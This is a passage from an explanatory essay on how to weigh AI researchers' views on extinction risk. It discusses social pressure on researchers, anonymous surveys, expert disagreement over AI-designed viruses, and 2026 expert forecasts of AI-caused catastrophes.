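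Others suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Conitzer doubts that any company would choose to advertise how damaging its product could be. But researchers may still feel pressure to sound worried. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" within about a day, so signing it cannot have been very risky for their staff, and a colleague who thought it foolish may have preferred to keep quiet. Field points out that people in the wider debate insult each other as "doomers" and "accelerationists", so people on either side risk being insulted if they speak up.

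Anonymous surveys are a better guide to researchers' private opinions than public statements are. They suggest that many researchers take AI risk seriously, but few are as certain as the best-known people on either side of the debate.

### The limits of machine learning expertise

Machine learning researchers should be good judges of what a training method can do, yet they misjudged neural networks. Whether AI could kill most or all people also depends on biology, computer security and politics, where most of these researchers have no special knowledge. Hinton, for example, has warned that AI could design dangerous viruses. Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that assembling such a virus would probably fail, because every part has to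 come together in the right order and under the right conditions. His opinion deserves extra weight on this point, but it concerns only one route to catastrophe, and Hinton believes there are countless others.

The same article quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objects that predictions of extinction are too vague to prove or disprove. This is a fair criticism of many such predictions, but a prediction that AI will never cause extinction is just as hard to test in time to be useful.

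Forecasts of smaller, nearer events are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that a panel of AI experts, surveyed in May and June 2026, gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event does occur, they thought it as likely as not to happen by 2035. The panel's median estimate for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Nobody can check those estimates soon, but the experts' accuracy on the smaller events would be better evidence of how well they judge risk than anyone's record on neural networks.
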